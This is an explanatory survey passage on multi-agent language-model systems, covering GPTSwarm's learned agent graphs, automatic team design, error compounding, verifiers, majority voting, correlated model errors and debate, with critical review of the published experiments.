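DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, launched a commercial service, MGX, in February 2025 and later renamed it Atoms. Users describe a website, app or game, and a team of agents builds it. According to KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms*, MGX divides work into roles and uses structured workflows, as MetaGPT does. The roles now include a data analyst and a search engine optimisation specialist, and the base models are mostly open ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Ant-backed Chinese AI agent developer DeepWisdom aims to help solo entrepreneurs* (2026). The company reported 500,000 registered users in the first month and more than 10,000 generated applications a day by September 2025. These figures indicate demand but don't measure how many of the applications worked.

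In one of MetaGPT's example systems, which *REprompt* (2026) used for its experiments, a team leader now works out what the request involves and assigns the tasks before an architect does its part. This moves the design from a pure chain towards a centralised team. The leader can adapt the assignments to the request, but if it misinterprets the request, every agent below it starts from the same mistake.

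## GPTSwarm: agents as a graph that can be optimised

*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes both single agents and teams as graphs, so the same software can run, connect and adjust them. MetaGPT's developers decided by hand which agent reads whose documents. In GPTSwarm, a program makes part of that decision by trying many patterns of connection between agents and learning which ones tend to produce correct answers. A separate procedure improves the prompts.

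### Nodes, edges and the order of work

A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows, called edges. Zhuge and colleagues write an agent as

*G* = (*N*, *E*, *F*, *o*)

*N* is the set of nodes. Each node performs one operation, such as calling the language model, searching the web or reading a file. *E* is the set of edges, and each edge carries one node's output to another node. For each node *n*, *F* contains a routine *f*ₙ, which is the prompt or program that the node runs. The result of the output node, *o*, is the agent's answer.

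To find out how many electric bicycles Germans bought last year, an agent could use three nodes. The first writes a search query, the second runs the search, and the third writes an answer from the results. Each node receives the question *x* and the outputs *z*ₙ of all the nodes with edges leading into it, and computes *f*ₙ(*z*ₙ, *x*). The software runs the nodes in topological order, so each node runs only after every node that feeds it. The graph cannot contain cycles, because two nodes waiting for each other would never start. A back-and-forth conversation like AutoGen's therefore fits only if the developer makes each turn a separate node.

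A team, or "swarm", is a composite graph. It contains all the agents' nodes and edges, new edges between nodes of different agents, and a final node that combines the answers, for example by majority vote. If a second agent has a single node that answers the bicycle question from memory, an edge from the first agent's search node would let the second agent read the search results before it answers. Six edges are possible between these two agents, because the second agent's node can be linked in either direction with each of the first agent's three nodes.

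The simplest agent in GPTSwarm is a single model call with no loop or memory. By Kim and colleagues' definition, some GPTSwarm swarms are therefore closer to asking one model the same question several times than to a team of agents.

### Learning a probability for each edge

If each of *d* possible edges can be present or absent, there are 2ᵈ ways to connect the agents. The six edges in the bicycle example allow 64. The largest team in the GPTSwarm tests had 14 agents and 196 possible edges, which allow about 10⁵⁹, far too many to try. Ordinary calculus can't find the best arrangement directly either, because an edge can't be half present and the model's output is text.

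GPTSwarm instead gives each possible edge *i* a probability θᵢ. To draw a graph, the program goes through the edges in turn, skips any that would close a cycle, and includes each of the others with its own probability. It then runs the graph on a task and scores the result with a utility function *u*, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The goal is to find the probabilities that give the highest expected score:

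max over θ of 𝔼[*u*(*G*)], where *G* is a graph drawn with probabilities θ

The program estimates how to change θ with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. It draws *M* graphs and computes

∇𝔼[*u*(*G*)] ≈ (1/*M*) Σᵢ *u*(*G*ᵢ) ∇ log *p*(*G*ᵢ)

where *p*(*G*ᵢ) is the probability of drawing graph *G*ᵢ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Each graph changes the probabilities in the direction that would make the same graph more likely next time, and the size of the change is proportional to the graph's score. The program multiplies this estimate by a learning rate and adds it to θ.

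For example, suppose an edge has a probability of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The program draws one graph, which includes the edge and answers correctly, so the reward is 1. The edge contributes log θ to the log-probability of the graph, and the derivative of log θ is 1/θ = 2. The new probability is

0.5 + 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.7

If the graph had lacked the edge and still produced a correct answer, the contribution would be log(1 − θ), with a derivative of −2, and the probability would fall to 0.3. A wrong answer has a reward of 0, so it leaves the probability unchanged.

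A single update is unreliable because every edge in a successful graph gets the same credit, even if it carried nothing useful. Over many samples these errors tend to cancel out, while a helpful edge appears more often in graphs that score well. Subtracting a constant from the score makes the updates less noisy. In one experiment, Zhuge and colleagues subtracted 0.4, so complete failure counted as −0.4. In the example above, a wrong answer would then lower the probability to 0.42.

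This simple rule can also push a probability above 1. In their tests on MMLU, Zhuge and colleagues instead updated the logit, log(θ/(1 − θ)), which can take any value while θ stays between 0 and 1. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) still uses the same objective and gradient.

### Improving the prompts

A node's prompt determines what it does with the input it receives through its edges. To improve the prompts, the program runs the graph on a sample task and records each node's input and output. An improver, which can be a language model, then writes a new prompt based on this record, the current prompt and a short description of the node's purpose. In Zhuge and colleagues' example, a node with the prompt "generate Python code" has to divide two by one and return an integer. It writes `2 / 1`, which in Python gives a decimal number, so the improver adds an instruction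 to pay attention to data types.

The procedure updates each prompt as if all the others were fixed. This keeps the problem manageable but makes it hard to tell which node caused a wrong answer. If the query node in the bicycle example omits the word "electric", the answer node may accurately report a figure for all bicycles. The answer node's record looks fine, and changing its prompt would not help much.

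*How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-Based Agentic Systems* (Wang, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, addresses this problem. Its method starts with feedback on the final answer and works backwards through the graph. At each node, a language model works out how an input should have been different, taking the node's other inputs into account. The program keeps the new prompts only if they do at least as well as the old ones on a separate set of questions. The method beat three other prompt optimisers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

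### Teams with liars in them

Zhuge and colleagues first tested whether edge optimisation could protect a team from harmful agents. They built teams of two to 14 agents to answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and instructed half of each team to lie. Every agent was a single call to GPT-4 Turbo, and a majority vote decided the answer. The optimiser ran for 200 rounds, testing four graphs per round on one practice question each.

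The optimised teams recovered to about the level of one truthful agent but did not exceed it. Zhuge and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to the truthful agents' identical prompts. With three truthful agents and three liars, the team answered 83.0% of 153 test questions correctly, while a debate among the same mix of agents reached only 57.5%. DyLAN, which scores agents and removes the worst, answered one more question correctly than GPTSwarm (83.7%) but cost about $121 to optimise and run, compared with $7 for GPTSwarm.

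This test favoured GPTSwarm. The adversarial agents gave false answers to every question and stayed in the same place in the graph, and the optimiser had the correct answers to the practice questions, so it only had to learn which positions to ignore. Scoring each agent separately on those questions would probably have identified the adversarial agents too. Edge optimisation does not check individual messages, so it offers little protection against a more realistic fault, such as an agent that is usually right but occasionally invents a figure.

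Zhuge and colleagues tried to beat a single agent by giving seven truthful agents different roles, drawn at random from a list that included botanist, pilot and sommelier. After optimisation, the team scored 2.1 ± 1.1 points higher than the single agent. The single agent had no role, so the gain could come from the roles, the learned edges or having seven answers instead of one.

### Crosswords and the problem of tuning on the test

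The main test of edge optimisation used small crosswords with five-letter words. In the team of three agents, one used chain of thought (reasoning step by step), one used Tree of Thoughts (developing several partial solutions at once), and one used Reflexion (criticising a first attempt and trying again). The optimiser ran for ten rounds, with 20 graphs in each. The base model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The uncertainties in the table are standard errors.

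| Set-up | Share of words correct |
|---|---|
| Best result from three unconnected agents | 0.320 ± 0.042 |
| Random connections, each edge at 10% (the starting point) | 0.465 ± 0.051 |
| Random connections, each edge at 12.5% | 0.510 ± 0.055 |
| Learned connections | 0.575 ± 0.028 |
| Learned connections and improved prompts | 0.668 ± 0.006 |

The 12.5% version is the most informative comparison because it has about as many edges as the learned graphs, roughly 33. More edges mean more computation, so without this control, the extra computation could explain the improvement from 0.465 to 0.575. The learned graphs beat the control by 0.065, which is about one standard error of that difference, so the advantage could easily be chance. Connecting the agents at all made a much larger difference than learning which connections to use.

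A more basic problem is that Zhuge and colleagues tuned and scored the team on the same 20 puzzles, so the learned edges may suit these puzzles and not crosswords in general. The improved prompts are a greater concern because they could include worked examples from the same puzzles, and those examples might contain words that the team then had to find. The scoring was also generous because only the best solution counted when the team returned several, although a real user would not know which one that was.

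On HumanEval, Zhuge and colleagues optimised only the prompts, not the edges. They used a single agent that writes a program, runs the example tests in the problem statement and tries again if they fail. The optimiser added up to four worked examples to each prompt. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.88 as the agent kept learning while it worked through the problems. This is good evidence that examples in prompts help, but the experiment did not involve a team of agents.

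### Seven agents against one

GPTSwarm's best-known result comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. A team of seven Tree of Thoughts agents averaged 18.45%, compared with 9.70% for GPT-4 Turbo alone. Zhuge and colleagues used neither edge nor prompt optimisation in this test, so the result is not evidence that either helps. The team could also search the web and read files, which GPT-4 Turbo alone could not do.

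Their results on level 1, the easiest questions, separate the effect of the tools from the effect of more agents:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| One model call, no tools | 16.60% | 13 seconds |
| One Tree of Thoughts agent with tools | 25.66% | 71 seconds |
| Three such agents and a vote | 28.30% | 181 seconds |
| Five such agents and a vote | 29.06% | 291 seconds |
| Seven such agents and a vote | 30.56% | 415 seconds |
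| A person | 94% | 422 seconds |

The tools and the more elaborate method added about nine points. Adding six more agents raised the score by another five points but took almost six times as long. The five-point gain is uncertain because the scores of both the single agent and the team of seven varied by more than three points from run to run.

### Better connections or better prompts

A year later, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) at Google and the University of Cambridge compared the value of connections and prompts more systematically. *Multi-Agent Design* introduced MASS, a method that optimises both in three stages. It first improves the prompts inside small building blocks, such as a debate between agents or an agent with a critic. It then tries different combinations of these blocks. Finally, it improves all the prompts in the best combination together.

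MASS divides each block's score by the score of a single agent, and blocks with a higher ratio are more likely to enter the search. Most blocks were of little use. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, only debate raised the score, by about three points, while the other blocks left it unchanged or lowered it.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the base model, a single agent averaged about 63.5% over eight benchmarks, and the final MASS teams averaged 78.8%. Improving the single agent's prompt added about four points. Choosing the best small block and improving its prompts added about six more, combining blocks added about three, and the last round of prompt changes added one or two. Prompts therefore seem to matter more than connections, but these steps do not fully separate their effects. The second step also introduced new agents, and prompts were improved first,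 when any easy problems were still unfixed.

Zhou and colleagues also ran GPTSwarm and found that edge optimisation was better at removing edges from a fully connected graph, which saves computation, than at raising scores. The table below also includes their results for a single agent that reasons step by step.

| Base model and benchmark | Single agent | GPTSwarm | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH | 71.7% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
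| Gemini 1.5 Pro, HumanEval | 86.7% | 85.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 66.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, HumanEval | 75.7% | 73.0% | 84.7% |

GPTSwarm scored below the single agent in three of the four comparisons. Zhou and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but they used questions that the optimiser had not seen, which the crossword experiment did not do.

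On MATH, the best design that MASS found with Gemini 1.5 Pro was nine copies of the same agent with a well-tuned prompt, followed by a vote on their answers. It used no debate or critic. The best designs for questions that require several documents included debate, and those for programming ran the code. The search mostly rediscovered standard methods and matched them to the right kind of task.

Removing edges at random also saves computation, so even the claim that learned graphs save it needs a control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested GPTSwarm and four newer methods that remove agents or edges. They gave all five the same starting teams, prompts and base models, in 38 settings that varied the layout, the tools and the number of agents and rounds. For the four newer methods, random removal at the same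 rate preserved accuracy about as well on average.

In 13 of the 38 settings, GPTSwarm changed which agent had which role but removed nothing, so any change in its score there may come from the swapped prompts rather than better connections. Zhang and colleagues used small models with four to eight billion parameters, and stronger models might behave differently. They also show that the measure of cost matters, because a method can reduce the text that passes between agents and still increase the total length of their prompts, which is what a user pays for.

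### Searching over whole designs

GPTSwarm chooses among connections between agents that a developer has already written. Later methods also create the agents. ADAS uses a language model to write new agent systems as code, tests them, and keeps an archive of the results to build on. AFlow, whose developers include Zhuge and several of MetaGPT's creators, assembles workflows from ready-made operations using Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the designs that have done best so far.

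ADAS and AFlow each produce one design for a whole type of task. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) call such methods static in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, and warn that a fixed design can fail when the inputs or tools change. Dynamic methods choose a design for each input. For example, G-Designer generates a communication graph from the question and descriptions of the agents, and MaAS draws a team from a large network of possible designs. A dynamic method can answer an easy question with a single call and use a larger team only for a hard one.

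So far, the gain from adapting the design to each question looks small on ordinary benchmarks. MaAS averaged 77.42 against AFlow's 76.96 in *HierFlow* (2026), and 67.73 against 67.55 with one of the base models in *FlowMAS* (2026). The gap was larger on tasks with many steps, where *EvoMAS* (2026) reports an average of 34.8% for MaAS and 22.1% for AFlow. However, the test sets in *EvoMAS* were probably very small, because individual benchmarks have round scores such as 20%, 50% and 60%.

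Searching takes a lot of computation because the program normally has to run every candidate design on many questions. In *GLOW*, Guan, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from a design's graph and prompts whether it will solve a task. Its predictions were correct 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the type of task. Using these predictions instead of real runs cut AFlow's search time by 98.7% and lowered the average score by 0.031. Whether a search is worth the computation also depends on how often the resulting design is used, and *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) recommends that developers report both the computation the search takes and how often the design is used.

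The most serious challenge to automatic design comes from a comparison with a much simpler method. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and three other systems against a majority vote over five answers from one model. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, software repairs and web research, and the base models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases the vote did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The automatic designs were clearly better only on very hard maths questions, and only with the two strongest models.

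Jwalapuram and colleagues then tested whether the choice of tasks explained the result. They wrote 588 problems that should suit a team of agents. In each, the system has to look up share prices in long tables, calculate when each of several investors could have reached a profit target, and work out who was first or last. The calculation for each investor is independent, so agents can work in parallel, each with only the prices it needs.

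A team that the researchers designed by hand did well on these problems. One agent identified the parts of the problem, others extracted prices and did the calculations for each investor, and ordinary Python code compared the results. This team beat the automatic designs in both accuracy and cost, except with GPT-4o, which made too many reasoning errors. The automatic designs again failed to beat the vote. Many of them had agents with overlapping roles and amounted to little more than an expensive vote. The search methods therefore missed a good team design for this task.

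### Whether a learned design works on new tasks

A learned design is more useful if it also works on tasks that were not used in the search. The GPTSwarm paper reports one transfer result. Agents using GPT-4 Turbo solved 80% of crossword words with connections learned using GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 67% for Tree of Thoughts alone on GPT-4 Turbo. This shows that the connections worked with a different model, but not whether they would work on new puzzles, because the same 20 were used. GPTSwarm's learned probabilities are also tied to particular nodes, so when a developer adds an agent, its edges have no learned values.

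Later results suggest that the structure of a design transfers fairly well. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) found that searches in one subject area tend to find the same few layouts, as MASS did with votes for maths and code execution for programming. Its system, SWIFT, extracts rules from earlier searches and uses them to write a workflow for a new task in a single model call. These workflows also worked on four more benchmarks and with three other base models. When the researchers replaced all the operation names in the examples with random strings, SWIFT kept over 93% of its performance, so it was mainly reusing the structure.

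*ADIAS* (2026) reports transfer between tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household from the AutoGen tests. An agent tuned only on tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere succeeded on 94.0% of the official test set, which has several other kinds of household task. The best alternative succeeded on 78.4%. But all these tasks share the same kinds of rooms, objects and commands. Similarly, *Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows* (2025) found that a system trained on competition maths did well on GSM8K, which covers easier problems of the same kind.

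Transfer between less similar tasks is harder. According to *HierFlow*, MaAS needs new training data whenever the type of question changes. Training on a wider range of subjects does not reliably solve this. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) tested adaptive teams in areas such as law, science and maths, and found that training on several areas together did not consistently beat training on multi-document questions alone.

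Most published scores would not reveal this weakness, because researchers usually tune and test a design on one benchmark at a time. For example, a design tuned on maths problems might end in a majority vote, which would be of little use if the next request were for a market report. *OOPMAS* (2026) argues that real users send a mix of questions that need different kinds of answer, so it introduces two mixed benchmarks.

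## Theory: how errors multiply along a chain and survive a vote

Automatic searches for team designs often arrived at a plain majority vote. Elementary probability explains when such a vote works and why long chains of agents fail so easily. Both calculations start by assuming that mistakes are independent, so their results are only as reliable as that assumption.

### A chain without repairs

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If nobody repairs mistakes and they occur independently, the chance that the whole chain is right is

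*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at 99% per step, a chain of ten steps succeeds 90.4% of the time, a hundred steps 36.6% and a thousand steps 0.004%.

The arithmetic is the same whether one agent takes ten steps or ten agents take one each. A team does worse than a single agent only if the handovers add mistakes, such as a summary that drops an important footnote, and better only if some agent catches a mistake.

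Real chains are often more reliable than the formula predicts. Some mistakes are harmless, and in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, hallucination fell from one agent to the next. Mistakes also cluster in hard tasks, so fewer chains contain one. If half of all tasks are easy, with every step right, and half are hard, with each step right 90% of the time, the average step is still right 95% of the time, but ten-step chains succeed in 67% of cases instead of 60%.

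### Adding a verifier

A verifier now checks each step. It catches a fraction *c* of wrong outputs and mistakenly rejects a fraction *f* of correct ones. After a rejection, the agent tries once more, and the second attempt goes through unchecked.

A step can end up right in two ways. Either the first attempt is right and the verifier accepts it, which has probability *p*(1 − *f*), or the verifier rejects the first attempt and the second is right, which has probability [*pf* + (1 − *p*)*c*] × *p*. Adding these gives

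*p*′ = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*c* − *f*)

So the verifier helps only if it rejects wrong work more often than correct work. The table applies the formula to ten steps at 95%.

| Verifier | Each step right | All ten steps right | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 60% | 10 |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects no correct work | 98.8% | 89% | 10.4 |
| Catches 80%, rejects 10% of correct work | 98.3% | 84% | 11.4 |
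| Catches 80%, rejects 80% | 95.0% | 60% | 18 |
| Catches 20%, rejects 50% | 93.6% | 51% | 14.9 |

The verifier in the last row is worse than having no verifier, because most of the work it sends back is correct and the agent may get it wrong on the second try. If the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts its work, false rejections mainly add time and have less effect on accuracy. The verifier in the third row would then bring the chain to 89%, close to the 90% it would reach with no false rejections.

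All of this assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. An agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it the same way on the next try. In MetaGPT's colour-meter example, further attempts at the code would have followed the same mistaken document.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested how much the benefit of selectively passing questions to a stronger model depends on the verifier's quality. A cheap model, GPT-5-nano, answered each question several times, and the agreement among its answers served as the verifier, determining whether the question went to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This method was 12.1 percentage points more accurate than passing on questions at random for the same budget. When Chen added noise to the verifier until it was barely better than chance, the advantage shrank to 1.2 points.

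### Five votes

Voting is another way to correct errors. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

The numbers 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four agents are right. If each of the five agents is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But voting amplifies whatever tendency the agents have, so if each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 32% of the time.

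With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other, even by a small margin, the chance that the right answer wins approaches certainty as independent agents are added.

Next, let the agents share their errors some of the time. With probability *s*, a question affects all five agents in the same way, so they are all right (80%) or all wrong (20%). Otherwise they err independently. The vote's accuracy is then

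*s* × 0.80 + (1 − *s*) × 0.942

| How often the agents share their errors | Five agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 93% | 98% |
| Half the time | 87% | 90% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

The last column shows that shared errors put a ceiling on the vote, which no number of extra agents can raise.

Shared errors matter most for claims of very high reliability. Patel and colleagues, of the agent company Lyzr, calculate that five agents with a 5% error rate each have a joint error rate of about 0.1%, and that the system can reach 3.4 errors per million by adding agents, up to 13, when the vote is close. They state that this calculation assumes independence, which they justify by the use of different random seeds and sampling settings. A new seed can change a model's answer, but it cannot remove a misconception the model learned in training. If the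 agents share their errors just a tenth of the time, the five-agent error rate rises to 0.6%, and adding agents cannot lower it below 0.5%. To reach 3.4 per million in this simple model, they would have to share errors less than once in 14,000 questions.

### How often models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. For 71 models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a harder version with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models,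 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds the same with newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two replies was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

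Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. Five smaller open models, each run with two different prompts, made up a panel of ten judges. Their average correlation was 0.21, so together they carry about as much independent information as 3.5 judges. The three frontier models carry as much as 1.4. In a team that uses a panel of models as its verifier, three approvals from leading companies are therefore much weaker evidence than they look.

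Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. But the weaker judges also made more mistakes. The mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models on their own.

Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

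Pairwise correlations don't show how often every model is wrong at once. When that happens, neither a vote nor a program that picks the most suitable model can succeed, because no model has produced the right answer. Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. However, that is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

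Chen also found that multiple-choice tests hide this kind of failure. When 52 models answered graduate-level science questions with answer options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, the models tested all got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. With many models and four options, at least one will usually guess right. Teams in real use mostly write reports and code, where lucky guesses are rare, so multiple-choice results probably make voting look safer than it is.

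It may be possible to choose models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to measure how many patterns pairs of models shared in their writing, across 38 models. On ten benchmarks, the least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams of dissimilar models perform better.

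*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an Australian guide for organisations, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for this danger, in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. It distinguishes this from conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Conformity bias requires the agents to communicate, so it can affect a debate but not a plain vote.

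### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A vote then decides the final answer. Choi and colleagues measured the benefits of the debate and the vote separately by also counting the votes before the agents had read each other's answers. They tested five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

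| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, the averages overstate the vote's advantage over the two-round debate, which matched or beat it on five of the seven benchmarks. The vote's lead came from school maths and especially arithmetic, where the vote scored 99%, a single agent 81% and the debate 76%. With Llama, the vote was ahead on five benchmarks.

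Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents change their answers. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. When an agent reads the group's answers, it increases each answer's weight by the number of agents that gave it.

Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right, and the weights become 6 and 4, which is again 0.6. If four answers happen to be right, the probability rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. In general, if the weights add up to *W* and the agent reads *N* answers, the expected new probability is

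(*pW* + *pN*) / (*W* + *N*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, a debate may move the group towards or away from the truth, but on average it does neither.

In the model, debate can also make a vote less accurate. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round of debate is right 66.7% of the time, even though each agent is as accurate as before. The agents have all read the same five answers, so their later mistakes are no longer independent, and the vote corrects fewer of them.

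The proof depends on three strong assumptions: each agent is as likely to be right as the average of the agents it reads, agents count the answers without weighing the arguments, and the debate brings in no new information, such as a test result. The assumption that agents don't weigh arguments is the most doubtful, since debate is meant to let good arguments persuade more than bad ones.

There is moderately good evidence that real agents behave like the theoretical model. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average individual accuracy hardly changed from round to round. Results were similar with a 32-billion-parameter language model: voting and debate tied at 86.7% on one benchmark, and voting led by 94.3% to 94.0% on the other. When agents had different job titles, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions (up to 84.2%, against 82.4%) but worse on school maths.

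They also tested giving correct answers an advantage. When agents kept any correct answer they found, average accuracy with Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%. This method needs an answer key, so the result is only an upper limit. A practical version, which nudged agents towards the majority's answer, raised the debate's accuracy to about 76% but still did not beat the plain vote.

### Replies to the martingale argument

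Other researchers accept the mathematics but dispute how far it applies. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote under other conditions. According to the paper, the proofs are compatible because they model debate differently. Hu and colleagues treat the answers as clues to an underlying concept, while the martingale result requires agents whose beliefs match on average.

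*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more weight to confident answers. In the example above, suppose each right answer adds 1.5 to its weight and each wrong one adds 1. After a typical first round, with three right and two wrong, the probability of being right rises from 0.60 to 7.5/11.5, or 0.65. This works only if agents are more confident when they are right, and language models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their agents to state their confidence accurately and to take account of each other's. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also trains agents, in this case to criticise answers in a way that favours right ones.

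Zhu and colleagues also select more varied starting answers for the debate from a larger pool. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it doesn't change the updating rule. Their proof assumes much of what it needs to show, namely that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often. In their experiments on six benchmarks, the two changes beat both ordinary debate and voting.

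*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides debate's effect on accuracy into gains and losses. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and on 12 of the other 30 some agent has the right answer but is outvoted. If debate recovers the right answer on 6 of those 12, discovers it on 1 of the remaining 18 and turns 4 of the 70 right answers wrong, it gains 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 questions. Debate therefore needs outvoted right answers to recover, and agents that can recognise them. Experiments with planted errors have found that agents often adopt a peer's confident falsehood, so debate can also lower accuracy overall.

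In Zhao and colleagues' tests, debate gave almost no benefit with the older Qwen2.5-3B, as the martingale model predicts. With the newer Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% on eight sets of questions, and a vote using the same amount of computation averaged 71.6%. Most of that difference comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the difference is 0.8 points. So debate between agents with the same information can beat a vote, but the gain so far looks small outside particular kinds of question. These experiments all used small models, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a good argument.

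### A vote at each of a million steps

The best theoretical case for using many agents combines the two calculations. If errors multiply along a chain, voting is most effective at every step, before a mistake can affect the next one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with a system called MAKER.

Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

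In MAKER, each agent makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns its move and the new position, which go to the next agent. For each step, the program keeps asking new agents until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability *p* and there is a single rival answer, the right one wins with probability

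*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

At *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million steps, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Raising *k* to 4 increases this chance to 99%. The required lead *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

This requires small steps. If each agent made 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of its answers would be entirely right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would then cost roughly 2.7 times as much as with one move per agent. With 1,000 moves per agent, it would cost about 23,000 times as much, because two complete answers would almost never match.

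The program also discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Long answers were wrong much more often, and discarding malformed ones reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both mistaken. With *k* = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

A conventional program can solve the same puzzle in a few lines, so an agent that can write and run code could solve it without a million other agents. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can reliably carry out a very long series of instructions. Every prompt included the strategy, so the agents did not have to work one out.

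Several features of the puzzle make the method possible. Its steps are known in advance, so the program can assign each one without using a model to divide the task. The position of 20 disks fits in a short message, so an agent doesn't need to see the earlier moves. Each step has one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program can count votes by checking whether answers are identical.

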